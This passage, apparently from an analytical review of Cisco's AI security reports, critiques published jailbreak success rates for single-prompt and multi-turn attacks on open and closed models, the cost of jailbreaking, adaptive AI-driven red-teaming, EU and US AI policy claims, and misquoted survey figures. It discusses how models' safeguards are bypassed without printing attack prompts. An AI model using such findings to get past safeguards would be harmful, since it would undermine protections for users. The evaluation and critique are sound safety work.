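| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

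The averages are 13 percent for single prompts and 64 percent for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as "2× to 10×", but their results give ratios from 1.7 to 8.5.

The ratio also reflects differences other than conversation length. The single prompts and the conversations came from different sets of requests, and an attacker got several tries in a conversation but only one with each single prompt. According to the paper, the same prompt may succeed if someone sends it again. A fairer comparison would use the same requests and allow the same number of attempts in both formats.

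One model both ran the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and the paper warns of false positives and negatives. The size of the multi-turn test is also unclear. The paper counts 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 62 per model. But trying 96 aims with five strategies each would take 480 conversations, so 499 was more likely the number for each model.

Chang and colleagues infer that the differences between models reflect their developers' priorities. This is convincing for Mistral, because the company said that the model has no moderation mechanisms. It is less convincing for Google's Gemma, which they present as the product of careful safety work. The version they tested has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model, and a model that small may resist a complicated attack only because it can't follow it. The fine-tuning study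 scored understanding separately to catch this problem, but Chang and colleagues scored answers only as pass or fail.

Still, a company that tests an open-weight model only with single prompts will probably overestimate its safety, particularly if it adds no filters of its own.

### What the free tools check

The four open-source tools in the 2026 edition deal with model files and agents, not jailbreaks. Cisco lists them as Pickle Fuzzer, MCP Scanner, A2A Scanner and Skill Scanner. The fuzzer's test files follow the rules of the pickle format. If a scanner crashes on one or wrongly marks it as safe, it has a gap that an attacker could use. Skill Scanner looks for malicious behaviour, hidden instructions and vulnerable code.

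A scan covers only the version of a tool that was scanned. The fake Postmark package was harmless for its first fifteen versions, so a company would have needed to scan every update. Cisco has since added DefenseClaw, which is meant to scan each skill, server and plug-in before it runs and to enforce a company's rules for them.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

In May 2026 Cisco repeated the comparison on 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19 percent of single prompts and 11.16 percent of multi-turn attacks succeeded. The corresponding rates were 2.74 and 24.68 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 18.10 and 73.35 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning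 mode off had the highest multi-turn rate, 88.30 percent. Turning that mode on cut the rate to 43.47 percent.

Three Amazon models, by contrast, failed less often on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova Lite, for instance, failed on about 64 percent of single prompts and 29 percent of multi-turn attacks. Extra turns can hardly make an attacker's job harder, since the attacker can stop after the first. The most likely explanation is that the two tests use different requests and techniques, which is also a reason to be cautious about the 2025 ratios. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn score cannot replace a multi-turn one, and Chang told Help Net Security that companies should treat multi-turn resilience as a separate metric.

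These tests covered the models without the filters that a finished product might add. The team chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Conley and Chang don't say how much of the judging people did and how much was automatic. They classify the attacks using the taxonomy that *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) set out the previous December. Cisco now keeps a public leaderboard of single- and multi-turn results, which it plans to extend as developers release new models.

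An outside test found similar differences in the strength of developers' safeguards. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four newer models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, whereas an attacker could bypass those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Cost is arguably a better measure than success rate, because a determined attacker will keep trying until something works.

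Cisco's success rates also don't penalise a model for refusing too much, so a useless model that rejected every request would score perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests both whether models still answer harmless requests and whether their refusals withstand common attack techniques.

Agents need different tests, because the harm comes from what they do with their tools. Cisco's author page for Nicholas Conley mentions a new test of this kind, Agent Validation, in the free edition of AI Defense. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), a benchmark that Cisco released in December 2026, measures how good agents are at security work, including attack and defence, rather than how well they resist manipulation.

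In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced that Cisco's AI Defense would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in its "adaptive" testing, which will make the test attacks much more capable. The product's standard tests run through thousands of known categories and techniques. In an adaptive test, the customer describes in plain language what to look for, and the software studies the target, designs attacks for it and changes tactics based on the responses. Mythos will supply ideas for attacks and help write them. Customers will be able to direct the model only at registered systems they have permission to test, and each test will be traceable to a named person.

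A stronger attacker should find weaknesses that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. It could also raise success rates even if no model had become less safe, so Cisco's future figures may not be comparable with those in the 2026 edition.

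## Do its policy summary and its most quoted figures hold up?

Most of the events and dates in the two policy summaries are right. Cisco's interpretation of them is weaker, especially the 2026 edition's claim that AI policy around the world turned towards innovation in 2025. The adoption figures that the press quotes most come from real polls, but Cisco and others have misdescribed what some of them measure.

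### Policy in the 2025 edition

In the launch post for the first edition, Cisco counts more than 700 AI bills in the United States in 2024 and describes a state-by-state patchwork in the absence of federal rules. The number is plausible, since BSA, a software trade group, counted nearly 700 in state legislatures alone. It shows how much attention legislators were giving AI, but most of the bills failed, so it is a poor guide to how many rules a company had to follow. California's governor vetoed the best-known bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

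Adversa AI, another security company, puts the number of bills at "over 300" in its summary of the same edition but cites no source. Its more serious mistake was telling readers in May 2025 to prepare for enforcement of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump had revoked on 20 January.

Cisco is right that the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but hardly any of its duties applied then. The Act as passed had this timetable:

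| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already need safety checks |

Article 15 matters most to a security team. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to change how they behave, and it mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. In their December 2025 framework paper, Chang and colleagues link this article to some of their own attack categories. They also argue that hijacking a model's goals resembles offences in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, such as illegal access to a computer system. Links like these would be more useful to a company than a count of bills, but they need checking. For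 example, the paper's discussion of Article 15 uses the code OB-005 for "System Manipulation", while its list of categories gives that code to "Persistence", which covers attacks on an agent's memory and settings.

The 2025 post's other examples are real, but Cisco interprets them generously. Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science. Cisco presents Trump's January 2025 executive order as part of a move towards balancing AI security with faster innovation. The order directed officials to find and undo Biden-era policies that hindered American dominance in AI. It named national security as a goal but set no security requirements.

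Cisco also says support for innovation fits the themes of the February 2025 Paris summit. That is fair, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, and one of Britain's reasons was that the text did too little to address national security.

### Did policy turn "innovation-first"?

In its launch post for the 2026 edition, Cisco makes the bolder claim that AI policy worldwide shifted in 2025 from safety towards innovation and investment. The section, headed "An innovation-first approach for global AI policy", compares the United States, the European Union and China.

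The US federal government fits this description best. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove regulations that slow AI down, but it also contained much that was useful to security teams, including a proposed centre where companies could share information about threats to AI.

American states were moving the other way. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so companies still had to obey them in the meantime.

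Cisco's account of the EU contains a small error and a larger simplification. It refers to the "ratification" of the AI Act, but the Act is a regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt without national ratification. Cisco also describes broad political agreement on simpler rules. The European Commission did propose in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products, but many civil-society groups objected, and the proposal still needed the approval of Parliament and the governments. The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, so companies had more European AI rules to follow at the end of that year than at the start.

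China fits the heading least, even by Cisco's account. Cisco describes a "dual-track strategy" in which the state promotes AI throughout the economy while controlling the social risks of AI that imitates people or plays on their emotions. In September 2025, China began requiring labels on AI-generated content. In late December, its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that would require companion apps to remind users to take a break after two hours and to step in if a user seemed suicidal. The rules were still a proposal at the end of the year, so Cisco was early to describe China as "erecting a sophisticated digital apparatus" to control these risks.

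"Innovation-first" is a good description of what the White House wanted in 2025 and of the mood in Brussels, but not of the law, which grew stricter in California, the EU and China that year. The AI Act's deadlines, the fate of American state laws and China's draft were unsettled when Cisco wrote the edition, so a company checking its duties at the end of 2026 will need the current legal texts.

### 72 percent use AI, 13 percent are ready

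The most quoted comparison in the 2025 edition, that 72 percent of organisations use AI but only 13 percent are ready for it, almost certainly combines figures from different polls.

The 13 percent figure comes from the 2024 AI Readiness Index, for which a research company surveyed 7,985 senior business leaders in September and October of that year, at organisations with at least 500 employees. Cisco (2024) reports that 13 percent of companies were ready to use AI "to their full potential". Cisco made this judgement itself by scoring each company out of 100 on strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, culture and talent, and classing those above 85 as fully prepared. Security comes up mainly under infrastructure, where Cisco looks at whether a company's network can handle AI work securely. A company with excellent security could therefore miss the 13 percent because it had too few people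 with AI skills.

The 72 percent figure matches *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that AI adoption had risen sharply to 72 percent of respondents' organisations. Only half had adopted AI in two or more parts of the business.

If McKinsey is the source, the 59-point gap compares two different groups of companies, surveyed about half a year apart. It is also much easier to count as a user than to count as ready. A company counts as a user if it has adopted AI in a single department, but it counts as ready only if it does well on all six of Cisco's measures, so the gap would be large even if every company were careful.

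### 83 percent plan agents, 29 percent can secure them

The pair in the 2026 edition is better, because both numbers probably come from one poll, the Readiness Index of October 2025. It covered 8,000 senior IT and business leaders. Cisco published the results on a web page (Cisco (2025)) and in a press release, Cisco's *The Most AI-ready Companies Outpace Peers in the Race to Value* (2025). Between them they contain one 83 percent and two different 29 percents:

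| Result in the 2025 Index | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Plan to deploy AI agents | 83% |
| Fully equipped to control and secure AI agents | 31% |
| Fully equipped to detect or prevent AI-specific threats | 29% |
| Integrate AI into their security and identity systems | 29% |

The third row is the likely source of the report's 29 percent. The December 2025 framework paper, whose main authors, Chang and Tiffany Saade, also contributed to the report, cites the Index for the statement that 29 percent of companies are "fully equipped against AI threats". Both were working on the report that month.

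If so, Cisco changed the meaning in its launch post by writing that 29 percent of organisations felt "truly ready to leverage these technologies securely", meaning agents. The Index's figure for securing agents is 31 percent. Cisco changed the meaning again in its invitation to the webinar about the report, writing that 29 percent "believe they're prepared to secure it". "Prepared" is a much lower standard than "fully equipped", because a partly equipped company would be outside the 29 percent in the original poll but might well call itself prepared.

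The dates have shifted as well. The Index came out in October 2025 and covered plans for the next twelve months, so many of those plans were for 2026. But Cisco's post uses the two figures to describe the industry "at the outset of 2025", and SecurityInfoWatch writes that 83 percent planned to deploy agents in 2025.

The difference between 29 and 31 percent hardly matters to Cisco's main point. If 83 percent of companies plan to use agents and 31 percent are fully equipped to secure them, then between 52 and 69 percent plan to use agents without being fully equipped, depending on how far the two groups overlap. This assumes that every company answered both questions. The same calculation isn't possible for the 2025 pair if its two numbers describe different sets of companies.

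### How others retold the figures

Some of the worst distortions came from sources close to Cisco. The Deep Edge Podcast's *Securing the AI Frontier* is an interview with Anand Raghavan, a Cisco vice-president for AI products, about the 2025 edition. According to the episode's description, 72 percent of enterprises already run AI "in production" and only 13 percent feel "prepared to secure it". The 13 percent figure is based on a score for general readiness, not on enterprises' opinions about their security.

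The report's most dramatic number was also misreported. On 4 April 2025 the technology site VentureBeat ran the headline "Cisco: Fine-tuned LLMs are now threat multipliers—22x more likely to go rogue", which survives in Best of AI's *Cisco* (2025), an aggregator's record of the article. The 22 is a ratio of odds, and the fine-tuned models gave about 17 times as many harmful answers as the original. Cisco made this mistake first, and VentureBeat repeated it. VentureBeat itself added "go rogue", although the models in the experiment only answered harmful requests from people and did nothing on their own initiative.

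The full article, reposted as TaoDaily's *Cisco Warns*, goes further from the evidence:

- It says harmful output "soared by 2,200%". Twenty-two times as much would be a rise of 2,100 percent, and 17 times as much is a rise of 1,600 percent.
- It says that more fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce harmful outputs. The experiment didn't vary the amount of fine-tuning.
- It says the damage was worst in the biomedical and legal models. The three fine-tuned models gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate.

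VentureBeat's article also begins with criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT and then moves to Cisco's experiment as if both involved the same kind of fine-tuning, but Cisco's team tested models for professional use, not for crime. SC Media's *Weaponized LLMs escalating cybersecurity risks* summarises the article and repeats both the "22 times" and "2,200 percent" figures. Someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that Cisco had measured how dangerous the criminals' models are.

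VentureBeat and SC Media both leave out the 2025 edition's calmer assessment of AI risk. In the Japanese version, Cisco (2025) writes that most AI threats and vulnerabilities carry low to moderate risk on their own, and that attackers in 2024 mainly used AI to strengthen tactics they already had. Cisco believes the risk grows when companies adopt AI faster than they secure it.

Figures from other sources can also be misattributed to Cisco. Intelligibberish opens its article on the 2026 edition with the claim that 88 percent of organisations had confirmed or suspected security incidents involving AI agents in the past year, and lists that figure beside Cisco's 83 and 29 percent. The 88 percent is probably from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents.

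Cisco has a similar figure of its own, which makes the mix-up easier. Its 2025 Cybersecurity Readiness Index, a different poll from the AI Readiness Index, reports that 86 percent of organisations had experienced AI-related security incidents in the previous twelve months (Cisco, 2025). That figure covers AI in general, so it can't confirm a figure about agents.

### What Cisco's newer surveys add

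Planning to use agents is different from using them. In another Cisco survey, 85 percent of the large customers surveyed were experimenting with agents, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco builds security framework for safe enterprise adoption of AI agents*, but even a small trial could count as experimenting.

The Relentless Defense survey of September 2026 asks about heavier use. Cisco sorted the respondents' organisations into four groups by total score and compares the top group, the "Relentless Defenders" (8 percent of organisations), with all the others. The last column below is an average of the two, weighted by group size and calculated from Cisco's percentages.

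| | Top group | Others | All, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents extensively | 65% | 30% | 33% |
| Have governance over their agents | 86% | 37% | 41% |
| Are confident they would detect a compromised agent | 77% | 51% | 53% |

About a third of organisations say they use agents extensively, far below the 83 percent that planned to use them at all. The two results are compatible, since a company can carry out its plan with a single small agent.

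The difference between the 53 percent and the 31 percent from 2025 isn't evidence that security has improved, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The Readiness Index asked senior leaders whether they were fully equipped to control and secure agents, while Relentless Defense asked security staff whether they were confident they could detect a compromised one. A team could be sure of noticing a hijacked agent and still be unable to stop it. Both figures are also self-assessments rather than tests of anyone's defences.

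The comparison between the groups also needs care. Half of the total score depends on what Cisco calls friction, meaning organisational obstacles such as disconnected teams and scattered data, and half on how much a company protects and how fast it responds. Cisco reports that 71 percent of the top group saw their incidents fall, against 41 percent of organisations overall, and attributes this to better organisation. Better organisation may be the cause, but a company with fewer incidents also has more time to get organised. The Readiness Index has a related weakness, because its top group consists of the companies with the highest readiness scores, and these would be expected to report being readier than others to secure agents.

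Local coverage has already begun to reword the new survey. Gadgets Magazine's *ONLY 59% OF PH ORGANIZATIONS ARE CONFIDENT THEY CAN DETECT AND RESPOND* (2026) reports the Philippine results. In the magazine's summary, 59 percent of organizations are "very confident" that they could both detect a compromised agent and respond to it, which is stricter than both the headline and Cisco's global wording. If the question was the same everywhere, the Philippines did slightly better than the world as a whole, and the "only" in the headline is misplaced.
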